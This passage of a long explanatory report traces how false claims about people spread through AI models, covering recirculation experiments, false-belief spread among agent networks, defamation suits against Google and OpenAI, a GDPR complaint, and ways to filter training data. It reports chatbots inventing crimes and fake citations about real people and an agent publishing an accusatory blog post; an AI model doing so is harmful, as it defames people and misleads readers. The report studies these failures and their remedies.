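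At first the added answers usually improved search results. With one keyword search method, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results rose from 62.5 to 82 percent on one question set. But between the first round and the last, this share fell by about a fifth on the two sets for which the paper gives averages. Model-written text consistently ranked above human text and increasingly displaced it.

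The models' final answers stayed about as accurate as before, so someone checking only those would not have noticed the change. Chen and colleagues did not plant false claims about people. But if search engines favour model-written text in the same way, Brankovar's own correction could rank below several model-written articles based on the original post.

### False details in cautious articles

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, followed particular false claims through repeated rewriting. He took twelve facts, including birth dates, a county, a rocket launch and politicians' statements, and changed one detail in each to make a false version. Four models (Kimi-K2.6 and the Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4.1, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8) then wrote short articles for a general audience. Each model worked separately and wrote two articles per round for five rounds.

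Every article drew on twelve pieces of text. Throughout the experiment, six gave the false account and two gave the correct one. Two more provided context, and Liu varied the last two. After two rounds, he split the experiment into two versions. One version filled the last two places with the model's own articles from the previous round, and the other filled them with more of the original material, again with three false accounts for every correct one.

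Liu counted a false claim as complete if an article included the people or things involved, the event and the false detail. He counted endorsement separately, since an article can report a claim without adopting it. These are the results for the 96 articles that each version produced in the last round:

| Model | Complete false claim, original material → returned articles | False claim endorsed, original material → returned articles |
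| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 24 → 24 | 3 → 6 |
| GLM | 22 → 22 | 7 → 3 |
| Qwen | 22 → 23 | 4 → 3 |
| Kimi | 17 → 23 | 8 → 2 |
| All | 85 → 92 | 22 → 14 |

Returning the articles therefore increased complete false claims by 7.29 percentage points (95 percent interval, 2.08 to 13.54). Endorsement fell by 8.33 points, but its 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 22.92 points to a rise of 6.25, so that change could be due to chance.

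Even the increase is less general than the interval suggests, because Kimi produced six of the seven additional articles with a complete false claim, and the interval accounts for differences between facts but not for the choice of models. Most of the false claims also appeared without recirculation, because the original material was so heavily weighted towards them.

Still, the experiment shows how a claim can persist while articles become more cautious. A model with conflicting sources can write that some people say one thing and others say another, without deciding between them. The article then endorses neither version, but it contains every detail the next writer needs to repeat the claim.

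One of the twelve facts was that a NASA briefing about Mars took place in Washington. The false version moved it to Houston. With returned articles, none of the eight final articles endorsed Houston, compared with two of eight without them. But all eight still presented Houston as a possibility, compared with six without returned articles. One earlier article reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston". This described its sources accurately but identified none of the posts, and it made the number of copies look like evidence. A newspaper's line that Brankovar "has faced allegations" would have the same effect.

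How much the models already knew may also have mattered. No final article repeated the false claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president without challenging it. But a birth year for the musician Carlos Santana that was wrong by one year went unchallenged in seven of eight articles without recirculation and in all eight with it. A quotation that reversed Joe Biden's words in a debate went unchallenged in all eight articles both with and without recirculation. Models know far less about a bookbinder, so they would have even less reason to challenge a claim about her.

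Liu then tested whether removing the false detail from earlier articles would help. In the Houston example, he changed "place the event in Houston" to "place it in one location" and left the rest alone. Two models wrote new articles from the original and edited versions, and he ran the test twice. Across the twelve facts, the complete false claim went unchallenged in the first run in 35 of 48 articles based on the originals and 36 of 48 based on the edited versions. In the second run, both counts were 36. One new article restored the sentence about Houston word for word.

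The edits changed so little because six other pieces of text still supplied the false account. Many of the earlier articles also had no suitable passage to edit, so Liu changed only 28 of 60, counting those for three extra facts he used for development. The experiment is therefore a weak test of what would happen if the detail disappeared everywhere. Removing the detail did stop GLM from repeating one false quotation, from among the extra facts, in both runs. Someone who persuades one website to delete a false detail may see little benefit while the sources behind it remain online.

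### False claims among agents

Liu's experiment never stopped the supply of false material, so it can't show whether a claim would persist after its source was gone. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* with 540 invented claims about things that do not exist, such as a fitness band that Xiaomi never made. In their usual network of six agents, they told one to promote the claim and gave the other five no position to defend. For ten rounds the agents exchanged messages, kept private notes and searched a simulated web. Each round, the promoter published a new article supporting the claim, and so did any other agent that accepted it.

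When the researchers asked the models about the claims directly, the models accepted at most 9.1 percent. After ten rounds in the network, acceptance ranged from 33.7 percent for Claude Opus 5 in one arrangement of agents to 96 percent for Qwen3-32B in another. GPT-5.5 averaged 50.4 percent. A model can reasonably accept an article's description of an ordinary-sounding product when nothing contradicts it. But four Qwen models also accepted an average of 82.4 percent of impossible claims, such as ones that broke a mathematical definition.

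One GPT-5.5 agent's reasoning shows how an agent can mistake copies of a claim for confirmation. In the first round, it was uncertain about the fitness band because only one article mentioned it. By the second round, a neighbouring agent had endorsed the claim, and all three search results were articles by agents repeating it. The GPT-5.5 agent then accepted the claim and published its own article.

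Search was by far the most important channel. In tests with Qwen3-8B, agents that could only search accepted 85 percent of the claims, compared with 27.5 percent for agents that could only exchange messages and 6.6 percent for those that had only their private notes. In a separate test without any interaction between agents, a single promotional article among ten search results led to an acceptance rate of 88.1 percent.

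The claims also persisted when Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter halfway through but left its articles online. Acceptance among the other agents changed by less than one percentage point by the end. The researchers suggest that the other agents' own articles and notes help sustain a claim, but another of their tests points more to the promoter's articles. When the other agents never published anything, acceptance was 83.1 percent, close to the usual 84.4 percent. But the promoter remained active throughout that test, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the promoter had stopped.

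They also compared four ways of reducing false belief, again with Qwen3-8B:

| Measure | Agents accepting the false claim |
| --- | --- |
| None | 84.4% |
| Labels marking the original background pages as official sources | 83.4% |
| A reminder to judge independently and assess the evidence | 79.7% |
| One article refuting the claim, added halfway | 57.1% |
| A notice to every agent that the claim was false, sent halfway | 27.8% |

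Specific corrections worked much better than general warnings, which did little. The refuting article may have worked less well than the notice because the search results had only three places and as many as 30 other articles supported the claim. A social network for agents could send such a notice to all its members, but nobody can send one to every agent on the open web that might search for Brankovar.

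These networks were unusually favourable to false claims. The subjects were invented, no other information about them existed, and the agents searched for the exact wording of the claim. None of the claims accused a real person, and a model might treat such an accusation more cautiously.

None of these researchers combined the two loops by training a new model on the agents' articles. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that mathematical work on collapse has followed a single chain of models, although thousands of models draw on shared collections of text and add to them. Repetition in the second loop could keep a false claim from being lost in the first. If agents increased the documents containing a false claim from one in 1,000 to ten in 1,000, the chance that the next sample of 1,000 documents would miss the claim would fall from 37 percent to about 1 in 23,000.

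## A lawsuit over false statements repeated by successive Google models

Researchers can follow a false claim from one model to the next when they planted it themselves. Following one through products that people use is much harder, but a lawsuit against Google offers some evidence. Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued the company in a Delaware state court on 22 October 2025. He alleges that three of its AI systems, Bard, Gemma and Gemini, made false and damaging statements about him over two years. He is seeking $15 million, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*.

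His complaint, *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), begins with Bard, Google's first public chatbot. In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Bard had falsely described him as an admirer of a well-known white supremacist. Google merged Bard into Gemini two months later. The next dated output in the complaint is from 14 August 2025, when Gemma falsely stated that several women had accused him of sexual misconduct. The complaint lists 22 false statements between that day and 17 October, most of them about crimes or accusations. Starbuck is suing only over these 22, and Google has not argued that any of them is true.

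Claims Journal (2026) attributes the false accusations of sexual assault to Bard, but the complaint attributes them to Gemma and Gemini. Someone who read only the news report could conclude that the same accusation had lasted from 2023 to 2025.

### Shared data, the same pages or repeated invention

Google's models might have made similar false statements because they shared training data, retrieved the same pages, or each made the statements up. The complaint contains some evidence on each explanation, but it gives only one side's account and includes few of the prompts.

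Nothing in the complaint suggests that the models retrieved the accusations from a real page. When Starbuck asked Bard for its sources, it listed news articles, videos, social media posts and two books. The complaint states that all of them were fabricated, and that the links were dead or led to sites without the supposed content. Gemma's links had the same problems, and one opened Mediaite's general news page. Google's AI also attributed a non-existent article, with a title and a date, to a named Wall Street Journal reporter. One cited source, the congressional report on the attack on the US Capitol, did exist, but it doesn't mention Starbuck. The false citations don't rule out retrieval, because a chatbot could retrieve a real page and still invent its citations.

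The filings do not describe the models' training data. The best hint of a common origin is a nonexistent Rolling Stone article, which Gemma cited repeatedly in August 2025 and Gemini relied on on 1 October, according to the complaint. But the complaint gives no title for the article, and its supposed contents kept changing. Gemma used it to support false claims about Starbuck's treatment of women, his political tactics and his whereabouts during the Capitol attack. Gemini used it to support a false accusation by a fictional woman who does not appear in Gemma's answers. The two models' citations may have only the name of a famous magazine in common, whereas the versions of the false reference to Williamson and Piattoeva had the same title.

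The repetition of November 2023 is harder to dismiss. On 21 August, Gemma falsely reported that a woman had accused Starbuck that month. Five days later, Gemini gave the same month for a false accusation by a different fictional woman, and the non-existent Wall Street Journal article is also dated November 2023. But both models may have associated Starbuck with that month for an unrelated reason, or the person asking may have mentioned it.

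Most of the other details look like fresh invention. Gemini's answers of 9 September and 1 October both included fictional accusers called Emily, Sarah and Jessica, but Emily's false story was completely different the second time. Bard's false claim about the white supremacist isn't among the 22 later statements, although it is the one that a successor would be most likely to inherit. (The complaint does mention undated false claims about other "extremist figures".)

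Gemma also invented an accusation against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator. In a letter to Google, Blackburn (2025) described asking Gemma whether anyone had accused her of a serious crime. Gemma answered with a false accusation set during a 1987 election campaign, though her campaign was in 1998, and linked to error pages and unrelated articles as support. In a second letter, Blackburn wrote that Gemini did not make up an accusation when asked the same question. This is only one question, but it suggests that Gemma tends to invent accusations when asked about them, and that Gemini does not automatically repeat them.

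Another company's AI had already made one of the same false claims. Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its AI falsely stated that he took part in the Capitol attack, as Fortune reported. Gemma made the same claim on 15 August, a week after he and Meta announced a settlement. By then, many news reports had repeated the claim to explain that it was false. Slocum and colleagues found that models can learn a claim from its denial, so Gemma could have learned it from those reports.

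But Gemma cited no coverage of the Meta case, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, notes that the false statements in the two lawsuits were largely different. Two models could also independently make the same bad guess about a conservative activist and an event that many conservative activists attended. The complaint doesn't identify the version of Gemma. If that version finished training before Meta's AI made the claim, it could not have learned the claim from the coverage.

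Google told the court that Starbuck had deliberately misused its tools to make them "hallucinate" (state inventions as fact), according to Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer’s AI defamation lawsuit*. Feiner, in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on*, quotes Google's phrase "misuse of developer tools to induce hallucinations". If someone asked Gemini about the Rolling Stone article that Gemma had invented, the prompt itself would have passed the false source from one model to the other, which could explain some of the repetition. This explanation fits less well with the complaint's account of a woman whose mothers' group had looked Starbuck up and found the false accusations in a Google AI biography. In that account, Starbuck showed her on his phone that other companies' chatbots did not repeat them.

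Repeated invention is the best explanation for most of the 22 statements. Developers could test this with Gemma, which they can download and run without a web connection. They could ask it many times about Starbuck, then about fictional activists with similar careers. If Gemma produced false accusations about the fictional activists just as often, there would be little reason to suspect that its training data contained a false page about Starbuck.

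The lawsuit has also put the false statements on the web, whether or not they were there before. The complaint lists all 22, and the judge's ruling lists them again. The judge warns that the ruling will not always use the word "alleged", and one item in its list quotes the complaint without the words "Google AI stated". Software that splits or rewrites the ruling for training could drop the explanation that a chatbot made these statements and that they are false.

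### What a company must have known

Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. The ruling decides very little about who is right, because at this stage a Delaware judge accepts the complaint's factual allegations and asks only whether the plaintiff could possibly win, which is a lower bar than in federal court. Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, calls these rules unusually permissive. It also explains why Section 230, the US law that usually protects websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI-generated text.

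Google did not ask for dismissal on that ground. It argued that Starbuck had not shown that anyone else received the statements, that Google was at fault in the way the law requires, or that he suffered damage. Adams found his allegations sufficient on all three and accepted emotional distress as a form of damage.

The fault requirement is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. Both sides treat Starbuck as a public figure for now, so he must prove "actual malice", which in US law means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He will need clear and convincing evidence of this about the people at Google who were responsible for the statements. But a chatbot writes its answer when someone asks, so nobody at Google had read the 22 statements before users saw them.

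Starbuck responds that he had warned the company. He tagged Google and its executives in posts on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and he emailed an employee who had offered to help. His lawyers sent letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. Google replied publicly, in a statement quoted by PPC Land, that his claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations "that we addressed in 2023", but the lawsuit is over statements from 2025.

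In court, Google objected that the complaint did not include the letters' contents and that the letters had gone to its lawyers instead of its engineers. Adams, who had not seen the letters, ruled that they might have identified the same false statements and reached the right people, who might then have done nothing. Courts have accepted a refusal to retract as evidence of actual malice, so notice can help prove it.

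She did not decide how specific a warning has to be. A letter of 12 August could describe earlier false accusations, but not a sentence that Gemma first produced on 14 August. A newspaper can correct the article that a complaint identifies, but a model can produce a new version of the accusation the next day, with a different accuser and source. The company may then argue that nobody had warned it about that version.

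Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, highlights a theory of how Starbuck might prove actual malice, described in the ruling as "sensational." When questioned, Gemini had described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people Google's executives disagree with politically, and Starbuck offers this as a confession. Adams wrote that an AI tool might be able to examine its own design and report it accurately, so she would not reject the theory before discovery, the stage when each side must hand over evidence.

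The confession is very weak evidence, because a language model's account of its own design is also generated text and can be wrong. For example, Bard stated that Google had acknowledged its errors and apologised to Starbuck, which the complaint says never happened.

Gemini also produced a figure of 2,843,917 for the number of users who had received false information about Starbuck. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe an AI he otherwise called unreliable. Adams replied that she could not assume in Google's favour that the AI's output was never true, and she relied on the figure to infer that other people had received the statements. Her opinion therefore contains an unverified number from a chatbot. She calls it an allegation, but someone summarizing the opinion carelessly might report it as fact.

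### Why OpenAI won against Walters

OpenAI won an earlier case, *Walters v. OpenAI*, in Georgia on 19 May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely said the suit accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the main parts of the decision.

Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes produced false information, and he established within 90 minutes that it had done so here. AEI, a think tank, adds that ChatGPT had displayed a message that it could not open the link to the lawsuit. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence of what a more careful company would have done. He argued that releasing a model known to make mistakes was itself negligent, but the judge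 replied that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was. Walters did not dispute the testimony of OpenAI's expert about its efforts to reduce errors, and he conceded that he had suffered no damage. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the result hard to dispute on these narrow facts.

Google relied on this decision, but Adams pointed out that the Georgia judge had ruled after both sides produced evidence, while she had only a complaint and no record of which warnings Google's users had seen. Delaware law also does not require a reader to have believed the statement. Walters had argued only that OpenAI knew its model made mistakes in general, while Starbuck alleges that he warned Google about false statements about him. The Walters decision could still help Google later if Google proves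 that its warnings were prominent.

In the Walters case, the false claim did not spread beyond its first reader, Riehl, because he never published it. If he had copied the claim into an article, readers would not have seen the warnings ChatGPT gave him in the chat.

*AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (報新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese round-up that promotes its publisher's own reputation service, reviews five disputes. As of 15 November, no court had awarded damages in any of them. In one, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google because an AI Overview, a summary shown in search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River claims $24.7 million in damages for 2024. In January 2026, a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court.

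### The complaint about Arve Hjalmar Holmen

European data protection law offers another route, which doesn't require complainants to prove what a company knew. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people ask them to correct errors. On 20 March 2025, the Austrian campaign group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer.

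The false story contained some true details, including his home town and the number and sex of his children. The Decoder reports that nobody knows where ChatGPT got them. noyb searched newspaper archives and found no source for the false story, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. The model most likely invented the crime and got the true details either from its training data or from earlier in the conversation.

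That last possibility is hard to rule out. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* reports that noyb released a screenshot of the false answer but not the full conversation, in which Holmen had also asked about his brother. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was turned off and that the answer could be reproduced from other accounts, but it has not published evidence of this. The Decoder could not get the false claim from ChatGPT or four other chatbots.

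By the time noyb complained, ChatGPT had begun searching the web and no longer made the false claim. Dawn (2025) quotes noyb's view that the false information is still in OpenAI's system. That may be right, because searching the web does not change the trained model. If the search is off or returns nothing useful, the model may repeat the false claim.

But if ChatGPT invented the story, there may never have been a false record of Holmen to delete. The model may just tend to generate dramatic stories about little-known people, and it might produce a different one about him next time. Datatilsynet does not appear to have announced a decision, more than 20 months after the complaint.

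### Changing what a trained model says

A trained model has no entry for Holmen that an engineer could edit, because what it has learned is spread across its parameters. Heise's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, whose title refers to the false claim about Holmen, reports that in a 2024 complaint about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct the data but could block certain prompts.

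Blocking answers about a person hides everything true about them along with the error. The Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had gone to prison over a bribery scandal, when he was the whistleblower. According to 報新聞, OpenAI changed a newer version's answers about him, while an older version displayed an error message when anyone asked. Hood dropped the case, mainly because of the cost.

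Heise mentions a court reporter whom ChatGPT falsely described as a criminal because it confused him with the cases he covered. Hood's case looks similar. The model may have learned from accurate articles and attached the crime to the wrong name. If so, neither man could have fixed the problem by correcting a web page.

OpenAI now lets people request the removal of personal data from ChatGPT's answers. It reviews each request and may refuse. A successful request changes only ChatGPT's answers, so a false page stays online, where other chatbots and crawlers can find it.

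A developer can also train the model further on accurate text. Tian and Rizoiu found with capital cities that this can correct a model's direct answers without correcting decisions that depend on them. Meta tried to fix its models after Starbuck complained, but he said the fixes did not work. Their settlement gave him a role advising Meta on political bias and hallucinations. The surest way to remove a claim learned from a false page would be to train a new model without that page, but this is very expensive, and if a model invented the claim, there is no page to leave out.

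Downloaded models are even harder to correct. After Blackburn's first letter, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models. Blackburn replied that people had downloaded Gemma more than 200 million times and that developers had built it into hundreds of applications. Google cannot change those copies, just as Wikipedia could not change the copies of John Seigenthaler's false biography on other websites.

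### People who publish what a model wrote

The lawyer Joseph Meadows told The Daily Record (2025) that AI developers, platforms and anyone who uses AI to communicate could face a defamation claim. The law firm Benesch notes that people who knowingly spread someone else's false statement can be liable too. The firm says it is unsettled whether the publisher of a chatbot's answer is the company, the user who typed the question, or nobody.

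Publication is easier to prove for an agent's blog post, because anyone can read it, but fault is harder to prove. Suppose the bookbinder Brankovar sues the customer whose agent falsely accused her of selling his atlas. As a private person, she would usually have to prove only negligence, but the customer could say that he never read the post. A court would have to decide whether letting an agent publish unchecked accusations was negligent. The Walters decision would not help him much, because the blog's readers would not have seen the warnings that Riehl saw.

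If she were a public figure, she would have to prove actual malice, which the Daily Record says may be difficult when a person has relied on an AI's output, unless there were clear signs that something was wrong. An operator who never looked at the output might have seen no such signs, so the stricter standard could favour operators who supervise their agents least.

The dispute between Shambaugh and Rathbun's operator is unlikely to settle this, because Shambaugh did not consider the article libelous and would need subpoenas to find out whom to sue. A University of Tennessee coach's defamation case over AI-generated content may settle it sooner. *When AI defames, is a human to blame?* (Satterfield, 2026) presents that case as a test of human responsibility for what an AI writes.

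## Proposals to filter training data by origin

A lawsuit can begin only after somebody has published a false statement, and it covers one person's case at a time. Developers could act earlier by filtering training text by who or what wrote it, when, and on which site. Nobody has tested these filters on an agent's article about a real person, but tests on other text give a fair idea of what each would have done with Rathbun's article about Shambaugh.

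### Keeping only older pages

The simplest filter keeps only pages that a crawler stored before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, because hardly any of their text is machine-written. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl had stored since 2019 and estimated how many contained text that a model had written or edited. The estimated share was near zero before 2022 and about 24 percent in August 2026, having grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

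A date cutoff would have kept out Rathbun's article. The filter has to use the date the crawler collected the page, because anyone can put a false date on a page.

The cutoff would also have removed Shambaugh's reply, along with everything else written in the past four years. A model trained this way would have to search the web for anything recent, and could retrieve the same article that the filter had kept out of its training data. The cutoff would also let through older falsehoods, including the invented quotation in Maurice Jarre's obituaries. A developer could compromise by taking old pages in bulk and choosing newer ones more carefully, but would then need another way to choose the newer pages.

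### Detecting AI-written text

Some detectors of AI-written text, including Pangram, learn from labelled examples. Others measure how predictable the text is to a language model, since models tend to write predictable text. Both kinds miss some machine-written pages and wrongly flag some human-written ones.

Suppose models wrote 300,000 of the 1,000,000 pages in a corpus. A detector that catches 90 percent of these leaves 30,000 in the corpus. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the 700,000 human-written pages, it discards 7,000 of them. Published error rates for real web pages are higher. The table compares this example with the open version of the Pangram detector, using the rates and AI-written shares that Visokay and colleagues report.

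| Per million pages | Example | English-only pages | Bilingual pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine-written | 300,000 | 328,000 | 202,000 |
| Caught by the detector | 90% | 72% | 72% (assumed) |
| False alarms on human pages | 1% | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| Machine-written pages left | 30,000 | 91,840 | 56,560 |
| Human pages discarded | 7,000 | 30,240 | 227,430 |
| Machine-written share of the rest | 4.1% | 12.5% | 9.0% |

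On bilingual pages (English plus another language), the filter would discard more human pages than machine-written ones. The researchers had set the detector to wrongly flag 1 percent of human test texts, but it wrongly flagged a much larger share of web pages from before 2022. These false alarms clustered on particular sites, apparently because page templates triggered them, so the filter could remove every page of a small business like the bookbinder Brankovar's. The 72 percent figure is also uncertain, because it comes from a benchmark built largely with models from around 2023.

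Pangram's commercial version did far better. It flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, and its overlap with the open version implies that it caught about 87 percent of the machine-written benchmark texts. At those rates, filtering a million English-only pages would remove about 70 human-written pages and leave about 43,000 machine-written ones. But Pangram charges by the word, and Visokay and colleagues could not afford to run it on their whole sample, let alone on the billions of pages in a training corpus.

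A detector's results on its own test set are a poor guide to its results on other texts. In *DACTYL*, Thorat and Caines (2025) trained detectors by two methods that scored almost equally well on their test texts, then tried both on student essays from an unfamiliar collection. The best detector trained by the usual method caught 86 percent of the AI-written essays but also flagged 91 percent of the human ones. A detector trained by the other method caught 84 percent of the AI-written essays and flagged 0.66 percent of the human ones.

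A good detector would probably have flagged Rathbun's article. An operator who wanted to avoid detection could give the agent samples of human writing to imitate. Thorat and Caines found that many existing detectors struggled with text that models had written after seeing a human example.

A detector's result can also become an unproved claim about a person. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues mention no conclusive finding.

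### Watermarks and signed credentials

A company can also mark its model's text while the model writes it. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into two halves at every step, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In a text of 400 tokens, chance alone would produce about 200, with a standard deviation of 10. If there are 240, the excess is four standard deviations:

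(240 − 200) / √(400 × ½ × ½) = 4

Chance produces an excess that large in roughly one text in 30,000.

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander et al., 2024) found that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text slightly favoured the tokens that the watermark favours. With access to the model, the researchers could detect this preference even when only 5 percent of its training text was watermarked, with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm. The method can show that a model was trained on a large amount of another model's output. But a single article is far too short to leave a measurable trace, and a trace wouldn't show what the article claimed.

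A watermark would have kept Rathbun's article out of training data only if the company whose model wrote it had used one and let other developers check for it. Rathbun's operator switched between several companies' models, and anyone can run a downloaded model without a watermark. The watermark can also be lost when another model rewrites the article, because the wording changes even if the accusation stays.

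Signed credentials are another approach. Under the C2PA standard, software attaches a record of who or what made a file and a short digital fingerprint of its contents, then signs both. If someone alters the file, the fingerprint no longer matches. This suits photographs, whose file formats have room for the record, but plain text has no obvious place for it. Copying and pasting a paragraph drops the record, as does extracting text for a corpus. A program can hide the record in the text as invisible characters, but data curation may remove those too.

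A missing credential is also weak evidence against a page, since most trustworthy web pages have none. A valid credential certifies only a page's origin. If Ars Technica had signed its article about Shambaugh, the signature would have covered the invented quotations along with the rest.

### Source lists and quality scores

A developer could filter training data by website instead of judging the text itself. AI-written text is less common on established sites. In August 2026, its share was 11.6 percent on the most central sites in the web's link network and 27.5 percent on the least central. It was 29.5 percent on .com addresses and about 6 percent on .gov and .edu addresses. A list of approved sites would almost certainly have excluded Rathbun's blog.

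It would also have excluded most of what the web holds about ordinary people. Visokay and colleagues' two least central groups contain 99 percent of sites and 70.5 percent of pages, including small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The filter would have removed Brankovar's opening hours and the parish newsletter along with the false post about her atlas, but kept Ars Technica's article. According to earlier research described in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), a core limitation of rating a source as a whole is that its credibility depends on the claim. For example, a site can be reliable about software in general but wrong about what one programmer wrote.

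Quality scores don't solve this. One widely used score, which *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes, rates only how educational a page is, from 0 to 5. The program that assigns it was trained on 450,000 pages rated by a language model. Rathbun's rant might score badly, but a calmer version could pass.

Leaving a doubtful source in place and telling a model to ignore it also works badly. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models were told to summarise two sources and disregard the untrustworthy one. In one pairing, that source still influenced 43 percent of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29 percent by GPT-4o and 24 percent by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

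### Training a model on source labels

A developer could keep doubtful pages and tell the model where each page came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address in front of each document for the first 90 percent of training and left it out for the last 10 percent, so that the model would also work without addresses. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well across ten standard tests as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion.

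The addresses also influenced what the finished model wrote. Putting Wikipedia's address before a prompt made toxic text less likely. On a test of common sense, the model scored 7.3 points higher with a trivia site's address before the prompt than with the address of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses, such as factquizmaster.com, also worked. An agent's operator could therefore try publishing under a respectable-sounding domain name.

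Scrambled addresses still helped in training, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the labels mainly let the model group documents by source. This is a weakness for a new blog, because the model has few other pages to group it with. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores sped up training about as much as addresses did, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. A label that marked text only as "AI" or "human" would be very coarse. None of these experiments tested whether a model gives less weight to a false claim from a doubtful site.

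In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the aliases. The training data also included statements of who each alias stood for, each beginning with one of two meaningless tags. Statements with one tag always matched the answers, and statements with the other never did. The researchers then trained the model on new tagged statements without any questions. It relied more on those with the reliable tag, a small but consistent difference over 20 runs. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

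A model can learn which source to trust only if other training text confirms or contradicts that source often enough, and an agent's new blog has no such record. In one version of the experiment, where the trusted tag was usually but not always right, false statements under that tag influenced the model more than true statements under the distrusted tag. The invented quotations published in Ars Technica would likewise have more influence on a model that trusts the site.

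A model could also learn to cite its training text. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 documents about invented people an identifier and repeated it after every sentence. They then trained the model to answer questions about half of the documents and name the document that supported each answer. It answered 88.8 percent of questions about the other half correctly. When its answer was correct, its first choice of document was right 47.3 percent of the time.

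Citations could have shown a reader that an accusation came from an agent's blog, though they wouldn't have kept Rathbun's article out of training. The method is far from ready for this use. Repeating the identifiers lengthened the training text by about 80 percent, the model had only 1.1 billion parameters, and every fact came from exactly one document. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) propose searching for the source after the model has answered, with a program that ranks the documents most likely to support the answer. This avoids retraining the model but requires access to the corpus.

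### True AI text and false human text

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote a page, not whether it is true. If a reporter writes by hand that Brankovar "has faced allegations", the sentence would pass any test of human authorship. The Ars Technica article with the invented quotations would probably pass too.

The opposite error, removing accurate text, could be worse for the victim. If Brankovar asks a chatbot to help her write a clear reply to the false post, a filter that removes AI-written text could discard her reply and keep the newspaper's article. It would also remove accurate medical papers that a model had helped edit.

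A defender of these filters could answer that quantity matters. A person with a grudge might write three articles, while an agent could write three hundred. Filtering out machine-written text would remove most of the agent's articles, and the training experiments suggest that models rarely learn a claim that appears on only a few pages. This argument is good when agents publish many copies of a claim, but much weaker when a single agent's post has led to a few articles by people.

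### Counting independent sources

A better approach is to trace the reports of a claim to their origins and count the origins instead of the pages. Models do this unreliably. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on false claims about invented people. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims and phi4 accepted 21 percent. With three identical reports from different outlets, those figures rose to 71 and 90 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93 percent after a single report, which left little room for copies to increase the rate.

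*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found, by contrast, that most models strongly discount exact repetition. Better models may simply notice identical wording. In Metales and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the false claims after three identical reports, but all of them after three reports in different words, which agents can produce with almost no effort.

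*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether models would trace claims to their origin themselves. The researchers gave twelve models sets of five pages about fictional subjects. All five pages in a set traced back to one weak source, such as a forum post whose author admitted to guessing. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of cases, and the other five in at most 5 percent. When the researchers made all the pages sound equally neutral and changed only which page cited which, only three models' answers changed substantially. GPT-5.5, for example, called the claim established in 4 of 100 cases when the pages had one origin and in 93 of 100 when they had two.

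Some models could identify weak origins but failed to account for them in later answers. GPT-4o identified 97 of the 100 weak origins when asked directly, but when it had to answer from its own written summary of the pages, it called the claim established in 76 cases. Attaching its earlier judgment as a separate label reduced this to 3. However, when a poor model supplied wrong labels, the models that received them almost always repeated the mistake.

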